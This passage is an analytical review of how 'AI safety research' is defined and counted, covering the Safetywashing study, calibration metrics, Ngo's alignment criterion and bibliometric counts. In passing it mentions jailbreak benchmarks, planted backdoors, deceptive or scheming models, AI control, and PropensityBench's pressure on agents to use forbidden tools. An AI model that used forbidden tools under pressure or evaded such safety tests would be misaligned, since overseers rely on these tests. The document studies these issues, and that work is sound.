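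If a project's effects determine whether it is safety research, nobody can tell until long after it ends. Critch and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed about the effects of robustness research in the comments on Critch's post. Critch assumes that a company releases a product once it is reliable enough, so better robustness research brings the release forward without making the released product safer. Christiano thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so progress on robustness makes the released product more reliable and perhaps a little slower. Neither offered data. It would be strange if the status of all robustness research depended on how companies choose release dates.

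Alignment raises the same problem. The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe, because malicious people can do more with AI that obeys them. Kirk-Giannini gives reasons to doubt this in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* Even if Yum is right, it seems better to describe alignment research as safety research that backfired than to say it was never safety research.

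The remaining option is to judge a project by its design. On this reading, a project aims to reduce harm if its question, tests and measure of success are suited to finding, preventing or limiting some harm. The X-ray study qualifies, whatever the researchers hoped for, because it measured how a diagnostic program goes wrong at an unfamiliar hospital. This reading is the most defensible, and it treats identical experiments the same way, but it leaves some cases in doubt. For example, a map of the concepts inside a language model could help an auditor, a product team or nobody, and the study's design may not favour any of these outcomes.

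### Whether merit already favours catastrophe

Some people worry that a field defined by harm in general would neglect the worst harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such a field would only stop giving those harms automatic priority. If work on catastrophe does more to reduce harm than other work, a community that chooses research on its merits will choose it.

A definition that ranks research by the harm it is expected to prevent would, on some estimates, select little besides work on extinction risk. Suppose one project is certain to prevent 100 deaths, and another lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, the second saves 8,000 lives on average, 80 times as many as the first. Counting future generations makes the number far larger. But if the second project lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves 8 lives on average.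 No experiment could show which estimate is right, so the ranking depends on a guess.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that work on catastrophe will prove to have more merit, but they say so in a parenthesis and give no estimate. A reader who guesses differently can accept every step of their argument and still conclude that the field should be devoted almost entirely to preventing extinction.

There is also reason to think real committees would lean the other way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, and count this in favour of their view. A supporter of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that reviewers like evidence, which is plentiful for everyday harms but unavailable for catastrophes until it's too late, so a committee that sincerely tried to choose by merit could still underfund work on catastrophic risks. Harding and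 Kirk-Giannini don't answer this objection. A funder could address it by reserving part of its budget for catastrophic risks, without narrowing the definition of the field.

### Bias, privacy and misinformation

The Safety Conception covers bias, privacy, misinformation, economic harm and the energy that models use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that this breadth makes it trivial, and list research that it leaves out, such as work on whether those who hold power through AI do so legitimately, on justice for people AI has already harmed, on transparency as something valuable in itself, and on AI that helps people flourish.

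The list is hard to apply consistently. Earlier, the paper places the private concentration of power clearly inside AI safety, and it's hard to study that for long without asking whether the power is legitimate. The paper's definition also sets no limit on what counts as harm, and almost any wrong can be described as one.

Fearnley and Habli start from a stricter standard. They say that in safety science, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word "safety" has since widened to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice, and milder ones, such as low mood after too much time with a chatbot. They call this "concept creep", a term from psychology for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. They count existential risk among the new kinds, so anyone who uses the traditional meaning of safety to exclude bias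 research may have to exclude extinction risk too. This part of their argument is weaker because extinction is plainly harm to human health, even if loss of human autonomy may be a new kind of harm.

They decline to say whether the widening is good or bad overall. One benefit is that developers who write a safety case have to state which harms they mean. One drawback is that it causes quarrels within the field. Another, which they take from earlier work, is that mixing safety with other good qualities makes it easier to pass off a general improvement as a safety improvement.

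Harding and Kirk-Giannini only partly answer the charge of dilution. They explain why a broad field needn't neglect catastrophe, but not how a longer list of concerns affects a minister's attention or a fixed budget. They warn that a company could use talk of distant catastrophe to resist regulation today. But a company could just as easily exploit a broad label, citing its filter for offensive language as evidence of its commitment to safety while doing nothing about more dangerous behaviour.

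The comparison with a workplace inspectorate is not quite fair, because an agency has a fixed staff and legal powers, and a research field has neither. Medicine includes both acne and cancer without much confusion because cancer specialists have their own journals and budgets. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't rely entirely on that arrangement, because they want less separation between specialists.

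They have some evidence. Silva lists papers showing that methods for removing toxic language from models, or for detecting hate speech, can harm the people they should protect, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the papers present them as ethics research, and some appeared at ethics conferences. Silva's definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, so the classification alone is weak evidence. The separate coding of vocabulary is stronger evidence, because only 3 of 254 papers on race described the harm in terms of safety. Teams that build toxicity filters or hate speech detectors need to know about these side effects, even when the findings are classed as ethics research.

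The definition's breadth is a serious fault only if people use it to set priorities. A journal can use it to decide what is eligible, but politicians who adopt it still have to choose what to do first. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) reports that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, promised in 2023 to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". That promise did not commit the government to addressing the risks in any particular order.

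### The five subfields under each definition

| Subfield | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Included, because errors in new conditions hurt people now | Doubtful: Critch thinks it mostly brings releases forward | Included, because it measures and improves the reliability of a component |
| Adversarial attacks | Included, because the harm counts whether or not someone intends it | Included for Hendrycks, because a powerful AI could exploit flaws in a model of human values | Included, as a test of a component under the worst conditions |
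| OOD detection | Included, because a warning lets someone step in before harm occurs | Included for Hendrycks, because it might give early warning of a rogue system | Included, as an alarm that triggers a safe fallback |
| Explainability | Included if it helps to find harmful faults, but not if it only satisfies a right to reasons | Included if it might expose deception; explaining a refused loan is too small a matter | Included when it inspects a system for hazards; curiosity about networks is not a safety method |
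| Failure analysis | Included, because it starts from possible losses | Included only where the loss is catastrophic, as in studies of loss of control | Included as the central case, because these are the methods that define the field |

The three conceptions of what counts as safety research overlap more than the dispute suggests, but their reasons differ, and some are stronger than others. Under the Safety Conception, missed cases of pneumonia are enough for robustness to count as safety research. Many of the reasons in the catastrophic column are based on what a method might do one day.

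### The missing premise about future systems

Most of these methods work the same way however many people a failure would hurt. Group DRO, for example, runs the same way whether an error means a late report or a thousand deaths, though its designers can set it to penalize some errors more heavily. Hendrycks suggests using anomaly detectors to scan hospitals for engineered germs as well as to catch misbehaving AI. Failure analysis is the main exception, because it involves assessing how bad each loss would be.

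Silva's figures also show that most safety papers can't be identified as work on catastrophe by their topics. Although the study used a narrow definition of safety, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about subjects tied to catastrophe, such as scheming models, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Silva's conclusion that the field hardly studies the dangers it talks about goes too far, because an interpretability paper may be an attempt to catch deceptive models, and much work on catastrophic risk appears outside these conferences.

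To count most current work as safety research, a supporter of the Catastrophic Conception must therefore also assume that lessons from present systems will carry over to future, more dangerous ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two examples of what this might require. Methods for supervising models that produce only text would have to work on other kinds of model, and findings about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would have to hold for whatever replaces it.

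They regard the demand for such a premise as gatekeeping, because only people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception will bother to argue for it. That is a good objection to requiring the premise before work can count as safety research. But it seems reasonable to require it of anyone who claims to be reducing catastrophic risk, just as a researcher who tests a drug on mice has to explain why the result should hold for people.

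Methods developed for one setting have had mixed success in others so far. The Mahalanobis score began as a tool for small photographs and later helped to detect jailbreaks of language models. But the limit on pixel changes lost most of its meaning when attackers turned to text, and Hendrycks reported little exchange of knowledge between research on image attacks and research on text attacks. Hendrycks also records a worry that the backdoors researchers plant may be hidden quite differently from anything a deceptive model would conceal, so a detector that finds every planted backdoor could still miss what such a model hides.

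## Telling safety research from capabilities research

A hospital could miss fewer cases of pneumonia by switching to an X-ray program built on a more capable model. Its patients would be safer, but it would be odd to credit safety researchers, since the improvement would have come from general progress in AI. Safety research can also be defined as research that makes systems safer than ordinary progress would have made them.

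### Safety beyond the default

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that greater capability has mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it has the wrong goal. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the model more intelligent therefore also changes the risk in ways the score doesn't measure. The paper calls this side effect a capabilities externality.

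Differential safety progress is the part of a safety improvement that a general gain in capability doesn't explain. Suppose a researcher starts with model A. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capability, so it is fairly clearly safer. Model C has a better safety score than A but is also more capable, so its effect on overall risk is uncertain. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to aim for B.

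They propose that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety metric, then how much it improves measures of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Suppose that among ordinary image networks, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of AUROC in anomaly detection, and a new training method raises accuracy by 4 points and AUROC by 6. Ordinary progress would explain 2 of the 6 points, which leaves 4 points of differential progress. Effective robustness applies the same reasoning to distribution shift by measuring how far a model lies above the trend line for ordinary models.

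Many methods improve both safety and capabilities. An agent that better predicts the results of its actions will break fewer vases by accident, and will also be better at most other tasks. Training a model to satisfy its users tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot shows that more accurate image networks are usually better at anomaly detection, but that researchers can improve detection without raising accuracy much.

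Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the problems those models will have. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will build such models anyway, and that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on in the meantime.

### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues including Hendrycks and Mazeika, turned this idea into a test of benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper defines AI safety for machine-learning researchers as a set of goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Its language results come mainly from 26 chat models with public weights, such as versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the results cover only that generation.

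The researchers first gave each model a capability score. They took 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each one to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. Then they added up the rescaled results with weights:

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled result on the first benchmark, and so on. Principal component analysis (PCA) sets the weights, whose squares must sum to 1, so that the models' scores vary as much as possible. The resulting score, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks.

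The second step compares the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, r is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level behaves much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

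These are some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, and for image networks the measure of capability is accuracy on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Text questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, judged by how well people would like it | 78.7% |
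| GCG | Jailbreaks found by following gradients | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Iterated gradient attacks on images | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Two kinds of test are called "adversarial robustness", and their scores correlate with model capability in opposite directions. ImageNet-A and ANLI are fixed sets of examples, and more capable models do better on them, as they do on most fixed sets. GCG, PGD and TAP use a program to search for inputs that cause failures, and more capable models tend to do worse on them. This fits the advice to test defences against attackers who choose their attack after seeing the defence. It also suggests that a paper could report progress on "adversarial robustness" when the only improvement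 was a more capable model.

The negative figures need more careful interpretation. Most of the networks in the PGD comparison were versions of four designs, trained against attacks of different sizes. Training against larger attacks usually makes a network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, so a negative correlation is expected. It may reflect how the networks were trained more than whether capable networks are easier to attack. The WMDP figure is negative almost automatically, because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the score reversed.

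Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They did not test transparency or anomaly detection, which they thought lacked well-established benchmarks, so the study has no results for explainability or OOD detection. It has none for failure analysis either, and probably couldn't, because failure analysis examines whole systems and doesn't give each model a score.

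### Two ways to score calibration

Calibration is the clearest case of one property that looks like capability or not depending on the formula. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a language benchmark of general knowledge. Another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. (These figures use accuracy on the benchmark itself instead of the capability score.)

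The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c) × (1 − a(c))]

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer, and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Lower values are better for both terms.

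| Model | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims 0.9, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always claims 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always claims 1.0, right 90% of the time | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first two models are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a much worse score. The third is overconfident and still scores better than the second. A company could therefore train a more accurate model, report a better Brier score and advertise an improvement in calibration that hadn't happened. Ren and colleagues instead recommend the calibration error, which is the square root of the first part. They accept that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

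Their recommendation has a drawback, because the refinement term also measures something that matters for safety. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. The first always gives a confidence of 0.7. The second gives 1.0 on 40% of questions and is always right about those, and gives 0.5 on the rest and is right about half of them. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores differ (0.21 against 0.15), and a radiologist could use only the second model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Calibration error is also sometimes correlated with accuracy. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation was 47.9%, above the study's limit for a low correlation.

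### Correlation, cause and importance

A correlation across models does not show that capability makes models safer. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the study, pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply. If companies start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive without any change in the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing which models to include.

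One co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. The co-author thought the method made most sense for models built with similar techniques. This defence is sensible, but much weaker than a definition of the field.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that a raw correlation between capability and safety can come almost entirely from stable differences between models and between languages, whose causes are unknown. It tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general language ability had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, so more capable models seemed safer. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, meaning that a model that was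 unusually capable in one language was not unusually safe in it. The subtraction also removes any effect of a model's overall capability, so the result doesn't refute Ren and colleagues.

The small sample is another limit. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, so although the measured correlation for GCG was −28.4%, the true one could easily be zero. Some of the models were also related, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

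Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. If 26 models scored between 50% and 52% on a safety benchmark, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%. But a two-point gain would be too small for much safetywashing, and a technique that added 20 points would clearly be a safety advance. Another reader raised this problem, and a co-author agreed that the spread of scores matters as well as the correlation.

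Even a correlation that reflects a real cause doesn't establish how important the property is. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that improve with scale to capabilities researchers. But a high correlation shows only that more capable models do better, not that the best model does well enough or will arrive before people rely on a worse one. If a new model makes half as many harmful errors per decision, but people use it for four times as many decisions because it is better, the number of harmful errors doubles.

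The advice is still reasonable for dividing scarce effort, since companies have good commercial reasons to make models more accurate and fewer to make them resist jailbreaks. But as a definition, it would oddly stop counting some work as safety research because that work had succeeded. Ren and colleagues hope that developers will find training methods that improve safety properties along with capability. If they do, benchmarks for those properties will become highly correlated with capability, and work on them will no longer be separable from capabilities research. The researchers accept that the list of safety problems changes over time. But a vaccine researcher doesn't leave medicine when the vaccine becomes routine, and it seems better to say that a safety problem has become less urgent than to say it is no longer a safety problem.

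### Repetitions on newer models

The first half of the method has held up. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one general factor explained 75% across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), however, PCA treats all variation as common to the benchmarks and ignores measurement error, so errors can end up in the capability score. Earlier, when a reader asked why the original study didn't just average the benchmarks, a co-author answered that PCA gives more weight to the ones that separate models best, but suspected that an average would give very similar results.

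Evidence on the safety correlations is more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones. As with calibration, the correlation with MMLU depended on the metric. It was +0.76 for F1, the official score, but only +0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe.

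A small sample misled Wang and colleagues at first. Across seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

R-Judge also shows why a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, a point Ren and colleagues make too. A program that always answers "unsafe" needs no capability. Its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. With π at 0.527, its F1 is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A benchmark that scored each model by coin toss would also be uncorrelated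 with capability, but it would be worthless.

Some safety scores measure the filters around a model rather than the model itself. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The filters may well make the product safer, but a correlation between those scores and the models' capabilities would be meaningless.

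A benchmark can also have a sound metric and cover the wrong things. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. Just five were classified as covering documented problems that safety tests usually overlook, such as distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection.

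Researchers can also design a test to control for capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden by the rules. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages increasingly pressure the agent to finish. The forbidden tool is easy to use, so lack of ability doesn't explain why an agent avoids it. This comes closer to measuring what a model is inclined to do, although a more capable model may also be better at recognising an artificial test.

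### Ngo's objections and criterion

All of these tests assume that researchers can tell how a piece of work affects safety and capability. Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research*, thinks this assumption is usually mistaken. He argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" mainly describe properties of AI systems, and gives three reasons against sorting research by its effects on those properties.

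Safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research partly because nobody can predict the effects of research well. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Ngo lists alignment work that has helped capabilities or plausibly will. Training on human feedback makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks. Methods for supervising models can catch misbehaviour, but they can also produce better training data. Interpretability lets people inspect a model, and steering may draw more capable behaviour out of it.

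Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. People who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while others defend the same work. Most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to generalise far. Ngo calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities work. Most work on the X-ray program would probably be applications research.

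Ngo's alternative is to judge research by two traits. The first is a focus on the worst case instead of the average. The second is an attempt to understand a model's cognition, meaning what goes on inside it, instead of only its behaviour. Ngo takes this contrast from psychology, where behaviourists described patterns of behaviour and cognitivists studied the mental states behind them. The two traits give a table:

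| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Training on human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control here means preventing harm from models that may be misaligned, and agent foundations is the theory of goal-directed agents. Capabilities research is the work near the top left corner, and alignment research is near the bottom right. Ngo admits the exact placements are subjective.

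The criterion's clear advantage is that a reader can apply it to a paper without forecasting the paper's consequences. But it still relies on a forecast about types of research, because Ngo recommends the two traits in the expectation that work with them will do more to prevent misalignment. If effects are so hard to predict, this forecast is open to doubt too. The best answer is probably that a tendency across hundreds of projects can be easier to predict than the result of one, just as an insurer can predict accidents without knowing who will crash. Ngo supports the tendency with examples and analogies, but doesn't count how many projects fit it.

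The criterion is also meant for work against existential risk from misaligned AI, which is only part of safety research. OOD detection isn't in the table, but it is usually judged by average performance, so it would be some way from the alignment corner even when it saves patients. Failure analysis has the right focus on bad outcomes, but it often concerns people and procedures, and a hospital's reporting rule, for example, has no cognition to study.

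A later review of the post accepts its direction but proposes replacing "worst case" with a distinction between robust and fragile methods. Fragile methods work when a failure is tolerable and people can repair the system and try again, while robust methods are for cases where even one failure is too many. The review also recommends precision, preferably mathematical, and research on people as well as machines, since people are often confused about what they want an AI to do.

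### Research for the sake of understanding

One commenter preferred a simpler definition of alignment research, as work aimed mainly at making AI aligned. Ngo replied with the example of a researcher who just wants to know how neural networks work. Many people in the field expect such research to help alignment more than capabilities, but helping alignment isn't the researcher's goal. The commenter was content to call this work basic science, neither alignment nor capabilities research.

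Ngo's example was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability whose work Ngo considered among the most valuable for alignment. Ngo knew Olah and was confident that he cared about alignment, but couldn't say how much of his motivation came from this concern and how much from curiosity, and a stranger reading the papers would know even less. Ngo also thought that a rule based on motives would direct grants to people who say the right things, and that curiosity has a better record of producing breakthroughs. Another commenter considered Olah's work interesting but nearly irrelevant to alignment.

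The rule can also count too much as alignment research. Training a more powerful model in order to study its alignment would qualify by motive alone. The two-step test would at least record the gain in capability.

The commenter's best reply was that people usually know their own goals better than the long-term effects of their work, so their goals are a useful guide when they choose what to do next. That is true, but a funder or a journal has a different task. The commenter agreed that funders should judge a proposal by whether the research looks useful for alignment, whatever the applicant's intentions. For a study of how networks work, funders would have to ask what an auditor could do with the findings and whether a company could use them to make its models more capable.

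## How the definition changes the size of the field

Counting AI safety papers requires choosing a set of publications, writing a rule for what counts as safety research, and applying that rule to thousands of papers. The totals range from a few hundred to more than 50,000.

### ETO's broad count

The largest total comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness (including distribution shift and adversarial inputs), explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, monitoring, testing and the training of users. ETO usually excludes research agendas, studies of the field itself, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and philosophical arguments about what fairness is. Policy papers and papers that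 rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to count.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research agenda, so it would probably fail this test, although it helped define the field. ETO's rule is broad, but it excludes some work that a narrower rule would include.

CSET staff labelled sample articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple automatic tests, such as checking whether certain keywords appear, and kept those with a precision of at least 74%. It used these tests to label a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the labels. The 74% applies to each test, not to the finished classifier, which ETO says sometimes produces false positives. ETO also considered clues such as an article's year of publication. If a test treats recent papers as more likely to be about safety, the classifier may learn to do the same, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

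The classifier works on a collection of over 260 million publications from six databases, according to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018–2023, each about 2% of AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period to 2019–2024. For those years, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. The same calculation with ETO's country figures for all AI research gives roughly 1.84 million articles, so safety would now be about 3% of AI research.

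Some of the change between editions comes from changes in the database. In the 2018–2023 edition, about 13,500 articles had American authors, or 30% of the 45,000 total. The newer edition has fewer articles with American authors, although it covers a later period and American output was growing. ETO had improved its data on authors' employers between the two editions.

### A narrower rule at the leading conferences

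*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a July 2026 study, covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

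The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with a jump from 1.5% to 4.2% between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. The 25-fold rise starts from only nine papers in 2019, so if the model missed three that year, the true rise would be 19-fold.

The study divides safety into 17 subdomains. Interpretability is the largest (657 papers), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286). These four make up 73% of the total. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not among the 17, and explainable AI and reliability belong to a different class.

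Silva uses the same four classes and explains the boundaries in more detail. Adversarial robustness counts as safety if the model is a large language model or an agent, and as reliability if it is a narrow vision model. Interpretability counts as safety when it gives general insight into how models work, even if the model studied is a toy. Uncertainty estimation for narrow models doesn't count as safety. Silva keeps reliability as a separate class so that general gains in reliability aren't mistaken for safety, the same concern that motivated the Safetywashing study.

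The worry about counting general performance gains as safety research is reasonable, but Silva's rule sorts work by type of model instead. It excludes adversarial training of image classifiers, even though this usually makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures and so is hardly a general gain. The rule also affects measured growth, because a researcher who moves from attacking image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots starts to count as a safety researcher without any change of aim. Some of the recent rise in safety's share therefore probably reflects the whole field's move to language models.

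Silva's least certain step removed nearly a third of the papers. An initial screening found 3,172 safety papers, and a second stage removed those in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182. When Silva repeated the second stage with a model from another company, the two models agreed on 85% of papers. Most papers pass this stage, so two models would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, the agreement was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A person who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases, which is some reassurance about this step.

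### What the search terms put there

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used their review of 383 papers to argue for a pluralist view of AI safety. They think that tying the field to existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. They argue that a broader view would bring in more people and funding. Their evidence is the range of risks in the papers they reviewed. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, the category that includes papers on existential risk.

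Some of this breadth came from the search itself. Each paper from the databases had to contain a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate noise and outliers. One cluster in the review covers support vector machines and random forests, two standard classification methods, and how well they cope with noise. A search for "robust" would find such papers whether or not their authors had AI safety in mind. The review also treats the prominence of "robust" in the abstracts as a sign of what the field studies, even though the search had selected papers for that word.

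The search terms only partly explain the review's results, though. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened 2,783 candidates and kept only papers that stated a clear need for safe AI, among other conditions. The second most common risk was a lack of monitoring, which includes the opacity of neural networks, although none of the search terms referred to it. So the literature seems broad, but probably less dominated by work on noise and outliers than the review suggests. One could test this directly by dropping "robust" from the search and counting how many of the 383 papers remained.

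The review's choice of sources also favoured a broad picture of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it is mostly limited to peer-reviewed papers and leaves out the online forums where people discuss existential risk. Even a perfect count could show only that researchers already work on many risks. The review has no data on whether a broad label attracts money or dilutes attention.

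Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, extended the collection into a map of 3,555 papers, 1,780 on safety and 1,775 on ethics. The ethics half is everything from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, while the safety half combines the earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found that robustness was mainly a safety subject, but this is weak evidence about where robustness belongs, because many of the safety papers were found by searching for that word. The map is more informative about overlap, since explainability and distribution shift appear in both halves, including in ethics papers on whether a fair model stays fair when the data change.

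Citations can partly replace search terms as a way to find a field's papers. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups papers by who cites whom. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback). They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, then read samples and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers, under 1% of AI research. They estimated that 62% to 96% of the papers in each cluster were relevant, which would reduce the total to about 12,700.

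Of the 6,154 papers in the robustness clusters, 4,406 were in one cluster that dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems. It may have, but their search was also more likely to find papers on attacks than on accidents, because their keywords included "adversarial example" and omitted "distributional shift", which they considered too common across machine learning to be useful.

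Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote a separate search query for each subfield and adjusted it until about 90% of the results were relevant. They had to leave out verification because no query for it worked well enough. Subfields with their own vocabulary are easier to count, so they tend to look bigger.

### One detector under each rule

Suppose a team develops a new OOD detector for chest X-rays. Whether this is AI safety research depends on who is counting.

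The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* has the strictest rule. It lists work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a vast scale. One of its compilers called papers by Hendrycks "very borderline", because the work would probably happen even if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI.

| Count | Does the detector count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
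| ETO | Probably | The rule covers distribution shift and monitoring, though a paper that relies on benchmark gains is less likely to qualify |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Probably not | Reliability is a separate class |
| Silva | No | Work on the reliability of narrow models is not safety |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Only if the method has wider use | They excluded papers specific to one application |
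| Toner and Acharya | Probably not | None of their eight clusters is about OOD detection |
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | No | Hospitals would want the detector anyway |

The place of publication also matters. If the team publishes in a radiology journal, ETO's collection may include the paper, but the conference counts will exclude it under any definition. The type of model can also change whether work counts as safety research. For example, the Mahalanobis score can flag both unfamiliar X-rays and jailbreaks of language models. Silva's rule classifies the first use as reliability and the second as safety, although the formula is the same.

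### Changing the rule and keeping the papers

ETO's 45,000 articles are about 19 times the 2,328 from the conference study. ETO searched journals and conferences of every kind, while the conference study covered three venues and a different period, so the ratio doesn't measure how much broader ETO's definition is. Despite its broader definition, ETO classed a smaller share of the papers it searched as safety research, about 2% compared with 4.2% in the conference study. Safety papers are probably more common at leading machine-learning conferences than in AI publishing as a whole, much of which applies AI to fields such as medicine.

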